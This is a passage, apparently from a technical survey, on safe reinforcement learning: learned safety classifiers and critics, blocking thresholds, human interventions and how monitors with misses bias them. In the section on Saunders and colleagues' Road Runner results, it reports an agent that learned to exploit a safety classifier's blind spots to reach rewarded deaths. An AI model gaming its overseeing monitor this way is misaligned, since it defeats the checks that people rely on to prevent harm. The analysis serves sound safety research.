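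Learners of this kind usually keep past experience in a buffer and train on random batches from it. In one version of the method, the estimator has two buffers, one for safe states and one for unsafe states, probably because unsafe states become rare as the controller improves. If 1% of the stored steps are unsafe, 53% of random batches of 64 steps will contain no unsafe steps. With two buffers, a designer can fill half of every batch with unsafe steps. The second buffer also keeps old unsafe examples after the controller stops producing new ones, whereas a single buffer that discards its oldest contents would eventually lose them.

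Balanced batches distort the estimator's output, however. Suppose a share π of all steps is unsafe, but half of each training batch is. Where the estimator can't fully separate safe from unsafe steps, an output of p′ then corresponds to an actual probability of

$$p = \frac{\pi p'}{\pi p' + (1-\pi)(1-p')}.$$

With π = 1%, an output of 0.5 means a 1% chance that the step is unsafe, and an output of 0.9 means about 8%. A mask that blocks actions at outputs above 0.5 therefore blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe, not 50%. That bias is reasonable if the aim is to avoid misses, but a designer who reads the outputs as probabilities will see more false alarms than expected.

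Ro and colleagues report 37% fewer violations and faster convergence on the pendulum. They attribute the faster convergence to fewer violations early in training.

### What one small task can show

The text of the slides doesn't name the baseline for the 37%. It also doesn't give the number of training runs or the spread between them, which matters because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. Hamilton and colleagues' results with overrides, for example, depended partly on the random seed.

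Even if the 37% reduction in falls were reliable, it would not show how good the estimator became. Suppose a controller without an estimator falls in each of its first 100 episodes and never again. An estimator that is useless for 63 episodes and perfect from then on would reduce the falls by 37%. An estimator that prevents a random 37% of the falls throughout would give the same reduction, but only the first would be reliable by the end of training. Counting violations per episode late in training, independently of the monitor, would distinguish the two.

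The pendulum is also a favourable test. Keeping the bar up is both the task and the safety requirement, so whatever the estimator learns about falls helps the controller earn reward. There are only two pushes, so masking the wrong one leaves the right one. In a task where an unsafe shortcut earns more than the safe route, masking would block some of the reward, and there would be less reason to expect faster learning. The pendulum's state has only two variables, so it is easy to collect data from most of the states that matter. The experiment suggests that an estimator can help under these conditions, but it gives little evidence about whether one would help a robot with dozens of sensors.

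Ro and colleagues leave open how to ensure that the estimator's unsafe states are an *over-approximation* of the true ones. If U is the set of states that are actually unsafe and Û is the set that the estimator flags, the condition is

$$U \subseteq \hat U.$$

An estimator that flags every state meets this condition but is useless, so the flagged set should contain U without being much larger. A drop in violations doesn't prove that the set contains U, because a single unflagged unsafe state breaks the condition even if the controller has never visited it. On the pendulum, an engineer could check the estimator against the equations of motion. But a designer with reliable equations could use them to build a better monitor and would have less need of an estimator.

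### A classifier that takes over from a person

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained their classifier on the decisions of a person who watched agents learn three Atari games. The person saw each proposed action before the game carried it out. If the action was catastrophic, the person overrode it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. This took about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down.

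Saunders and colleagues then paused the game and trained a neural network on the record. Each example contained the game image, the proposed action and a label for whether the person had blocked it. The network, which they call the Blocker, replaced the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, while the game ran at normal speed.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose outcomes to treat as catastrophes. These were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. They chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the human overseer had to recognise imminent danger but needed no skill at the game. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar reason for training a separate recovery policy,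 which is especially useful when the boundary of safe behaviour is easier to recognise than the best policy.

A falling pendulum would be a harder case. A person who waits until the fall looks imminent will often intervene when the bar can no longer be brought back upright. The classifier would then also learn to intervene too late.

### Setting the threshold for few misses

The Blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each proposed action, and blocks the action if the number is above a threshold. If the output is an accurate probability p, a miss costs C_m and a false alarm costs C_f, blocking is the cheaper choice when

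$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking an action should be about 0.001. A classifier with the usual threshold of 0.5 would allow an action with a 40% chance of catastrophe.

Saunders and colleagues chose the threshold without having to quantify how bad a miss is. The designer starts with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and raises it gradually until the agent can learn the task. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, they also gave blocked and unblocked examples equal total weight in training. This raises the outputs for rare catastrophes, as Ro and colleagues' two buffers could.

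False alarms far outnumber correct blocks once the agent has learned to avoid catastrophes. During the human phase in Pong, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so a classifier that wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions would make about 3 false blocks for each real catastrophe. After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and the same classifier would make 2,000 false blocks for each real one. A missed catastrophe would do as much harm as before, so the reason for a low threshold still holds, even though the false blocks might tempt an operator to raise it.

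A test on recorded data also can't show that the threshold is low enough. The Pong training set contained only 120 catastrophes. Even if a classifier caught all of another 120, its miss rate could be as high as 2.5%. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and a 2.5% miss rate would let through 250 of 10,000 attempts. The long training run after the person leaves is therefore a much more demanding test than the recorded examples.

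### Results in the three games

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders had no catastrophes and still played well. Saunders and colleagues also applied the Pong Blocker to agents with other architectures and learning algorithms, and to one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe without preventing the agents from mastering the game. A classifier trained on one agent can therefore protect another, at least when the catastrophe is as easy to recognise as a paddle in the wrong part of the screen.

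In Road Runner, deaths on the first level fell from one every 200 frames without oversight to one every 10,000 with it. At that lower rate, 16 million frames of training would still include about 1,600 deaths.

An earlier version of the Road Runner classifier did much worse. An agent can gain in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of an easy level instead of facing a harder one. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the agent reached situations that looked unlike the classifier's training examples, and the classifier failed to block deaths there. The agent learned to exploit this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

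A person would presumably have recognised these deaths easily, so the classifier was at fault, not the supervisor's knowledge. Its low average error did not prevent them, because exploring for reward amounted to searching for inputs that the classifier got wrong. Test data from the human phase could not have revealed the problem, since the agent was not yet visiting those situations.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the 20,000 frames they had used to train the classifier. After they retrained it, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Correcting labels may not solve the general problem, though, because an agent that trains for longer may reach other unfamiliar situations. They suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes.

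### Forgetting, and why the classifier has to stay

To find out whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues also trained agents whose catastrophic actions a person blocked only at first. After that, the agents could carry out these actions but received a large negative reward for doing so. In Pong and Road Runner, this penalty was larger than the maximum reward an agent could get in an episode, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games.

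In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty may have been too small. The size of the penalty can't explain what happened in Pong. In that game, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained agent attempted catastrophic actions while the Blocker was still in place. They varied whether the agent chose its actions at random according to its policy's probabilities and whether it was still learning.

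| How the agent chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 (0) |

With learning on, always choosing the most probable action increased the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, which suggests that random exploration wasn't the main cause. Turning learning off reduced the attempts whether or not the agent chose actions randomly. This led Saunders and colleagues to blame *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier lessons when a neural network trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no new data about it. Updates from the rest of the game keep changing the same network and can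 gradually raise the probability of a catastrophic action. The agent then has to cause another catastrophe to relearn the penalty. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

This is a reason to keep an estimator running after the controller seems to have learned to avoid violations. An attempt rate of 0.012 per episode would mean about 120 catastrophes in 10,000 episodes if nothing blocked them. The experiment used A3C, a 2016 algorithm that learns from recent experience and keeps no buffer of older steps. Algorithms that replay old violations may forget less, although a full buffer can lose those violations too.

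Turning off learning is another option, but only for a controller that has finished training and works in an environment that doesn't change. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tested removing a shield while the agent continued to learn, either by switching it off after 1,000 episodes or by gradually lowering the probability that it acted from 1 to 0. Gradual removal led to considerably fewer violations than training with no shield, but did not prevent them all. The experiment doesn't isolate forgetting, since the agent may never have learned to avoid an action that the shield always blocked.

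The estimator, too, can forget old alarms if it keeps learning. Saunders and colleagues avoided this by training the Blocker once and then leaving it unchanged, so it could not adapt when the Road Runner agent reached new situations. Ro and colleagues' estimator learns alongside the controller, so it can use new alarms, and its separate buffer of unsafe states should help it retain the old ones.

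### How much human time it takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to spend as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where t_human is the time for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe seen, and N_cat is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs in its training data. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

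The estimate depends heavily on ρ, and ρ was low in Pong only because an untrained agent keeps trying catastrophic actions. If Saunders and colleagues had started with an agent that already avoided most of these actions, so that ρ was 100,000, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. A safer agent therefore takes longer to supervise, and so does one that learns quickly, because it stops producing examples sooner.

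Games with hidden dangers would take even more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many rooms, walking off a ledge could count as a catastrophe. An agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years. More capable agents would need fewer frames now, but the person would still have to wait for them to reach each danger.

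One way to save time is to lower ρ by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes while a person is there to block them, or by training such an agent in a simulator. Another is to let the person rest while the agent is in familiar territory and call them back when it approaches something new. Saunders and colleagues point out that whatever decides when to call the person must, for every new kind of catastrophe, either block the action or make sure the person is watching. This requires recognising every unfamiliar situation instead of every danger, which may be easier, but the same 120 examples do not solve that problem.

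### Whether an estimator can know more than its supervisor

Ro and colleagues need their estimator to outperform the monitor that trains it, whereas a perfect copy of the human supervisor would have been enough for Saunders and colleagues. Whether an estimator can outperform its supervisor depends mainly on the kind of errors the supervisor makes.

An estimator trained on a supervisor's labels can flag unsafe actions that the supervisor missed, if the misses are random. Suppose every action in some region is unsafe and the supervisor flags a share q of them at random. With enough of these labels, the estimator will learn to output q throughout the region, so it will flag every action there if its threshold is below q. The supervisor has to catch more than half of the unsafe actions if the threshold is 0.5, but catching 2% is enough if the threshold is 0.01. A low threshold therefore corrects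 for a careless supervisor as well as an uncertain classifier, provided that the supervisor rarely raises false alarms. If the supervisor also flags 2% of safe actions by mistake, an estimator with a threshold of 0.01 will block safe actions too.

Saunders and colleagues used this effect to clean their data by manually checking frames where the Blocker classifier disagreed with the person's label. A disagreement can reveal a labeling mistake because the classifier has learned from the person's other decisions on similar frames.

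An estimator can also give more detail than its labels. TraCeS (Low and Kumar) uses a verdict on the whole run to infer which step caused a violation. Similarly, if engineers use later alarms to label the steps before them, an estimator that receives the pendulum's velocity can learn to warn earlier than a monitor that measures only the angle. An estimator trained only to reproduce the monitor's current verdict will learn to ignore the velocity.

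If a danger never leads to an alarm, q is 0 and no threshold above zero will catch it. The estimator might still flag such a state because it resembles others that the monitor flags, but the Road Runner classifier shows how unreliable guesses based on similarity can be. A person can label dangers that no written constraint covers, but only those they notice.

### What an intervention means

Methods from 2025 and 2026 take more account of why a person intervenes. *MILE* (2025) models when and how people take over from a robot. In the Atari experiments, the person saw each action before the game carried it out. Showing each action in advance is usually difficult and slow on a physical robot, so the person has to act on a belief about what the robot will do next. *MILE* learns a model of that belief together with the robot's policy.

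Its account of when people intervene builds on the probit model, a standard way to describe a choice between two options. In the simplest form of such a model, a person who expects a gain Δ from intervening, at a personal cost κ, does so with probability

$$P(\text{intervene}) = \Phi(\Delta - \kappa),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 1, the probability is 84% if intervening costs nothing and 16% if κ = 2. A busy supervisor may therefore produce far fewer labels than an attentive one, although the robot is equally dangerous in both cases. If the person wrongly expects the robot to stop in time, Δ is low and they probably won't intervene. When this happens repeatedly in the same kind of situation, the result is a systematic miss, and a classifier that treats silence as safety will copy it.

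A person may be right to intervene but then take a poor corrective action. RLIF, which *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes, allows for this by giving the learner a negative reward when the person takes over, without assuming that the person's next action is close to the best one. The intervention then works much like an alarm with a penalty, so the learner again receives no penalty for a danger that the person overlooks.

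People also intervene for reasons other than safety. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a model to detect when a robot needs help during real-world manipulation tasks. The model estimates the likely value of the robot's actions and checks for signs that progress has stalled. It then chooses a promising target from past interventions and produces actions to reach it. The method improved task success and substantially reduced human interventions. The paper concludes that the main problem in this kind of training is slow, unproductive exploration, not catastrophic failure.

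That finding suggests a problem with training a safety estimator on intervention records. If most takeovers happened because the robot was stuck, a classifier trained on them will mainly learn to recognise being stuck. It will raise false alarms in harmless situations, and dangerous ones may be too rare in the data for it to learn them well. Recording a reason for each intervention would help, and Saunders and colleagues had already suggested asking the person to explain what made an action catastrophic.

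*UniIntervene++* trains its intervention model online, together with the controller. The model decides when to take over, which corrective actions to use and when to return control. A person can still take over as a backstop. Each takeover for safety labels a state that the model handled badly, which is more informative than another example of a danger the model already detects. There may be few of these labels, though, because a person who has watched the model succeed many times will expect it to succeed again and may intervene too late.

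## Training a safety critic from experienced failures

An estimator that copies a monitor's current verdicts can warn no earlier than the monitor does. A safety critic can, because it predicts future failures instead of labelling the present state. It is a value function like the Q of ordinary reinforcement learning, but it estimates the discounted probability of a failure instead of the return. Three papers from October 2020 set the pattern that later critics follow or try to correct. One of them, by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, uses the Bellman equation

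$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big].$$

The failure signal I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the controller takes in s′. A failure ends the episode, so later states don't contribute to the estimate. An action mask can then block every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε and let the controller choose among the rest.

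### One failure, three states

Suppose a robot stands on a platform. In state A it is in the middle, in state B it is at the edge, and in state C it has fallen. "Forward" takes it from A to B and from B to C. "Back" takes it from B to A and has no effect in A. Let γ be 0.7 and ε be 0.1, the defaults in Srinivasan and colleagues' method, SQRL. The untrained controller picks each action half the time, and all estimates start at zero.

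The robot now falls once. State C has a value of 1, so going forward at the edge gets an estimate of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The average over the two actions in B is then 0.35, so going forward from A gets 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245, although that move didn't itself cause a fall. If the updates continue, the estimates settle at these values:

| | Forward | Back |
|---|---|---|
| A (middle) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| B (edge) | 0.70 | 0.16 |

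All four estimates are above 0.1, so the mask blocks every action, including stepping back from the edge. The estimates are correct for a controller that keeps acting at random. But once the mask blocks going forward at the edge, the robot can't fall, and the other three estimates should be zero. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect the critic's training data with the masked controller, so that the estimates reflect how the robot will behave.

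The discount also limits how early the mask can block actions that lead to failure. A failure that is certain to happen in k steps has a value of γ to the power k, which is 0.118 for six steps and 0.082 for seven. With these settings, the mask blocks actions that lead to certain failure within six steps and permits those that lead to it later. The pendulum at 5 degrees and 0.6 rad/s needs 14 steps to reach half a radian. If that tilt counts as a failure, the mask blocks nothing for the first eight steps, although failure was unavoidable from the start. A discounted critic can therefore have systematic misses even when its failure signal is perfect.

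### When the failure signal has misses

Suppose the monitor that supplies I(s) detects each failure independently with probability q, and the episode ends at a failure whether or not the monitor detects it. Every estimate for a given controller then shrinks to q times its correct value. With q = 0.75, the estimate for going forward at the edge falls from 0.7 to 0.525. The mask still blocks that action, but it now detects inevitable failure only five steps ahead instead of six. A designer who knows q can correct for this by lowering the threshold to 0.075, similar to the correction for silent labels.

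The shrinkage is smaller if a miss lets the episode continue and the robot stays in the failed state, because the monitor then gets further chances. The value of that state becomes

$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)},$$

or 0.91 in the example.

Systematic misses make the critic underestimate some risks, as they do with Hao and colleagues' risk function. If the monitor never detects a fall from this edge and no other alarm follows, all four estimates stay at zero and the mask permits the step over the edge. The mask can even make that step more likely by removing other actions. Suppose a controller chooses with equal probability among a safe action, a dangerous action the monitor detects and a dangerous action it always misses. When the mask removes the detected action, the probability of choosing the missed one rises from a third to a half.

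A critic can correct one kind of systematic miss, in which the monitor raises its alarm too late. The angle-only pendulum monitor labels the bar at 5 degrees and 0.6 rad/s safe, then raises its alarm about five steps later. A critic that receives the velocity and treats the alarm as a failure gives the earlier state a value of about 0.7 to the fifth power, or 0.17, so the mask would block the push that leads there. The Bellman equation carries the failure back to the steps before the alarm, so nobody has to relabel them. However, the critic also learns the monitor's false alarms, and it can't correct a miss when no alarm follows the violation.

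These effects follow from the equation. None of the studies below measures them, because none trains a critic on a failure signal with known misses.

### Failing first where it does less harm

A safety critic is least accurate early in training, when the controller is most dangerous. An untrained critic may permit every action or block every action, depending on whether its risk estimates start low or high. SQRL therefore splits training into two phases. In the first, the controller practises an easier task in a setting that can tolerate failures, such as a simulator, while the critic learns from those failures. In the second, the controller learns the real task with the trained critic as a mask, and its objective includes a penalty for proposing actions that exceed the risk threshold.

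During the first phase, SQRL selects actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, since these show most clearly where the boundary lies. In the second phase, if no proposed action falls under the threshold, SQRL takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that such actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much further reward in that episode.

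They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- A point with noisy movements had to reach a goal, either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way round.
- A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4 without falling.
- A five-fingered hand had to turn a cube further than it had in practice, without dropping it.

On the bridge task, SQRL fell in 1% of attempts. With SQRL, the walking robot fell about 5% of the time while learning, and with SAC, the same learning algorithm without a critic, it fell about three times as often. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than every method it was compared with, but SAC performed that task better. The threshold worked as intended on the bridge task, where the controller took the long way round with ε = 0.05 and went between the pits with ε = 0.2.

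The failure signal was always correct, which is a reasonable assumption for falls and dropped cubes. Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every controller in the second phase stays below the risk threshold, but the proof requires an exact critic and practice data that cover everything the controller meets later. A monitor that misses violations breaks the first condition. Even with a correct signal, the critic was too pessimistic early in training and rejected most safe actions. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore used the unmasked controller to choose the next action a′ in the update. This is less consistent with the theory, but it stopped the critic from basing its targets on its own early mistakes.

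### A second policy for getting out of trouble

Masking requires at least one of the controller's proposed actions to be acceptable. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) avoids this requirement by training two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. If the critic's risk estimate for its proposed action is above the threshold, the recovery policy chooses an action that lowers the estimated risk instead. One version of the recovery policy learns directly which actions have low estimated risk, and the other plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.

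The critic starts from recorded violations instead of a practice task. For a task in which a robot gripper has to pull out one block without toppling the others, the recordings contained 20,000 steps, including 363 violations. In an experiment that removed parts of the method, performance was much worse without pretraining, while stopping all updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. As few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Pretraining seems to answer the objection about early errors, provided someone supplies failures in advance, and this task did not need many.

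The task policy's records pair the action it proposed with the outcome of the recovery action, as if the proposed action had caused that outcome. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the controller rarely completed the task. Hamilton and colleagues found the same problem with PPO agents trained under an override.

The main measure was the number of successes divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method across six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. On a physical surgical robot, with three runs, it scored about 3 times higher. The competing methods included a fixed penalty for violations and a version of SQRL. Every method that used a critic started from the same recorded violations, so the difference came from how they used the critic. The ratio leaves out some information,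 since 99 successes with 4 violations score the same as 199 successes with 9.

A violation can happen because the critic failed to raise an alarm or because the recovery policy failed to act on it successfully. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often recovery was already under way when a violation occurred:

| Task | Recovery policy that learns directly | Recovery policy that plans |
|---|---|---|
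| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Avoiding obstacles, physical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the simpler tasks, the critic usually raised an alarm, although some alarms probably came too late. On the physical robot, it missed every violation. The robot task was also the only one of these with a learned failure signal, while the simulations had correct signals. The learned signal came from a neural network that classified collisions from the robot's readings and joint positions. Thananjeyan and colleagues give no error rate for this classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether the critic's misses came from the classifier's errors or from the critic's own errors in judging the camera images.

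The discount factor γ had to suit each task. A high γ spread the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. By the same calculation as for SQRL, the chosen values let the critic detect inevitable failure two to eight steps ahead, depending on the task.

Dangers that the critic misses could be worse with a recovery policy than with a mask. A mask allows actions that lead to a missed danger, but a recovery policy selects the actions with the lowest estimated risk, and that estimate is zero for a danger that the monitor always misses. If the robot is near both such a danger and a safe area, the recovery policy may steer it into the danger because the critic gives both the same estimate.

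### Adding caution everywhere

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, reduce the risk of misses by training the critic to overestimate danger. Their training objective raises the estimates for actions that the current controller would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. If the critic is a simple table, setting the derivative of this objective to zero gives

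$$Q_C(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The target is the usual Bellman estimate, π is the controller's probability of taking the action, π_D is the action's share of the stored data in that state, and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.05, an action that makes up 10% of the data but is now taken by the controller 30% of the time gets an extra 0.1. With the percentages reversed, it loses 0.03. The critic is therefore pessimistic on average over the controller's actions, but not about every action.

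This gives only temporary protection against a systematic miss. When a controller first moves towards a danger that the monitor misses, the action is rare in the data and its estimate rises. As the controller repeats the action, it becomes more common in the data, the ratio approaches 1 and the added caution disappears. If the failure signal still doesn't indicate a failure, the estimate returns to zero.

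The controller samples up to 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold depends on recent failures:

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \hat V),$$

where χ is the acceptable probability of failure per episode and V̂ is the average in the previous round of training. If failures exceed the acceptable level, ε becomes negative. No action with a non-negative estimate passes, and the controller takes the least risky one it can find. An incomplete monitor interferes with this adjustment as well. Suppose the limit is 10% and the controller fails in 12% of episodes. A monitor that detects three quarters of the failures records only 9%, so the threshold stays positive when it should be negative.

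Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update, which holds with high probability:

$$V_{\text{new}} - \chi \;\le\; e - H\Delta + \gamma H^2 m\sqrt{2\delta}, \qquad H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the new controller's failure probability exceeds the acceptable level. On the right side, e is the sampling error in the recorded failure rate, Δ is the average overestimate of how much risk an action adds, δ limits how far the controller can change in one update, and m is the largest average change in risk that the new controller causes in any state. If misses turn the overestimate into an underestimate, Δ is negative and the bound rises. With γ = 0.99, an underestimate of only 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound. The last term can add much more, about 14 when δ and m are both 0.01. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the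 bound is informative only if each update is very small.

In five simulated navigation, manipulation and locomotion tasks, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report failure rates up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, with competitive task performance. They assume the failure signal is correct. They also point out that a controller learning online from such a signal has to fail a few times, so pessimism cannot reduce the number of failures to zero.

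### Putting the caution where it is needed

Pessimism can also stop exploration. In the platform example, a mask that blocks all four actions and then falls back on the action with the lowest estimated risk might leave the robot in the middle forever. The robot would never walk to the edge and back, so it would never collect the data that could show this is safe. The conservative training objective can also raise the risk estimates so evenly that they no longer show which direction is safer.

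Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to keep the caution and avoid the side effect by making the critic most cautious where its predictions are uncertain and the predicted cost is high. For each stored step, they measure how strongly a small change to that step would alter the critic's parameters, and treat a large effect as a sign of uncertainty. If this measure is u, the step's weight in the conservative part of the training objective is log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A step with u = 1 gets a weight of 0.69, or 1.39 if its predicted cost is above average, while a step with u = 0.01 gets at most 0.02.

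A second step refines the most uncertain estimates. For each one, the method finds nearby states and actions with confident predictions, interpolates a cost from them, and moves the estimate towards that cost while limiting how much the critic changes at once.

The table compares four learners by average reward and cost per episode, in that order. The first has no safety critic. Lower cost is better, and the limit is the highest cost the controller should incur.

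| Task | Limit | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
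| FetchReach | 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic earned more reward than both older critics in four of the six tasks, which supports the claim that uniform caution is wasteful. The evidence that it is safer is weaker. The paper's headline figure is a reduction in violations of about 40%, and its results section gives nearly 40% for CarButton1. That reduction is relative to the learner with no critic, and both older critics had slightly lower costs than the new one on that task. The new critic stayed within the limit in only two of the six tasks. The reported results are also average costs rather than counts of violations, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation that Bethell and colleagues report.

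In a separate test on CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted cost with the true one. The error in the map's slope, which the controller uses to decide which way to move, was 0.58 for the plain critic, 1.95 for the conservative critic and 0.10 for the new critic. The conservative critic was best overall at separating safe from unsafe areas, despite having the largest slope error.

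All of this assumes the cost signal is correct. If the monitor misses the same danger every time, the critic's uncertainty is a poor guide to risk, because after many visits to a dangerous state with no reported violation, the critic predicts zero cost there with low uncertainty. The refinement step might then treat that state as a reliable neighbour and spread its low cost to nearby states.

### Doing without the discount

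The discount makes the Bellman equation easy to solve by guaranteeing exactly one solution, but it also makes safe and unrecoverable states harder to tell apart. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* compensates by setting the penalty for a failure at step t to 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), which grows with time. In theory, unrecoverable states then have negative values and safe ones positive values, however distant the failure. But the penalty becomes very large in long episodes, reaching about 376,000 at step 100 with γ = 0.9. In practice, the designer raises the threshold above zero to allow for errors in the learned values.

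Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, remove the discount altogether. Their critic gives each action a value of 0 (safe) or 1 (failure is unavoidable):

$$b(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1-I(s)\big)\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

An action is unsafe if the current state is a failure or if every action in the next state is unsafe. On the platform, the correct solution gives 1 to going forward at the edge and 0 to the other three actions. The equation doesn't depend on how the controller behaves later, so a random controller no longer makes stepping back look dangerous.

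But without the discount, the equation has more than one solution. Setting every value to 1 also satisfies it, because stepping back from the edge then counts as unsafe if both actions in the middle are unsafe, and those count as unsafe because they lead to states where every action is unsafe. This *spurious solution* blocks every action. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a region where a suitable controller can stay safe forever and that cannot be entered from outside. Such a solution can still leave out some safe states, so it may cause false alarms.

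Known-safe data help the critic avoid the spurious solution. On the platform, it is enough to know that staying in the middle is safe. This means at least one action in A has a value of 0, so stepping back from the edge also has a value of 0, and so does walking from the middle to the edge. On a pendulum, the designer can supply states near the upright position, where a small push keeps the bar balanced. The algorithm fits a neural network to these examples, adds the transitions it identifies as unsafe, and retrains until all the labels agree with the equation.

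In a pendulum simulation with five training runs, this method had significantly fewer failures during training than an established discounted critic. The trained controller was almost perfectly safe. The discounted critic could match that only with strict thresholds, which left the controller fewer actions to choose from. The experiment assumed a correct failure signal and dynamics without randomness. The second assumption matters because a binary value doesn't distinguish any chance of unavoidable failure, however small, from a certainty.

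Castellano and colleagues did not test missed failures, but their algorithm takes safe examples only from the designer, so it never treats the absence of an alarm as a safe label. If misses are random, a single detection could therefore be enough to mark an action as unsafe for as long as that step stays in memory. A false alarm would persist in the same way. If misses are systematic, the theorem covers only the failures that the signal reports. If the monitor never flags the fallen robot and the robot then lies still, both 0 and 1 satisfy the equation for that state, and the network's output depends on how it generalizes from similar states.

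For systems with randomness, Jang, Park and colleagues, in *EigenSafe*, describe safety by how quickly the chance of having avoided failure declines. After enough steps, this chance usually falls by a nearly constant factor at each step:

$$P(\text{no failure by step } t) \approx c\,\varphi(s)\,\lambda^t.$$

The factor λ measures the safety of the controller as a whole, and φ(s) measures how safe starting in state s is relative to starting in other states. For the random controller on the platform, λ is 0.81, and starting at the edge is 62% as safe as starting in the middle. A version of φ for actions compares the safety of the actions available in a state. These quantities need no discount, and they avoid a problem with the probability of never failing, which is zero from every state if each step carries some risk.

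In four simulated tasks with four training runs each, the method balanced reward and safety better than three other learners. Jang and colleagues also used it on a robot arm that had to pour almonds into a pan without spilling them. The critic learned from 150 successful runs and 203 failures, then ranked 50 candidate actions by estimated safety at every step. Higher-ranked actions generally worked better, except for the top-ranked one, and the tenth-ranked action gave the best results. Jang and colleagues attribute the exception to actions unlike any in the training data. Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk can therefore select one whose risk the critic has underestimated, which is also a concern for Recovery RL and the conservative critic.

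EigenSafe also depends on failure labels, which were correct in these experiments. If the monitor never flagged the fall from the platform, the method would learn a λ of 1, the value for a controller that never fails. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may overestimate safety before the controller has settled and can have trouble telling a safe region from one with little data.

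## Using a dynamics model or a safety margin

A shield with a model of the dynamics can predict a failure that has never happened, whereas a safety critic has to be trained on failures first. The model predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so the shield can simulate what would follow from a proposed action and reject the action if the simulation ends in failure.

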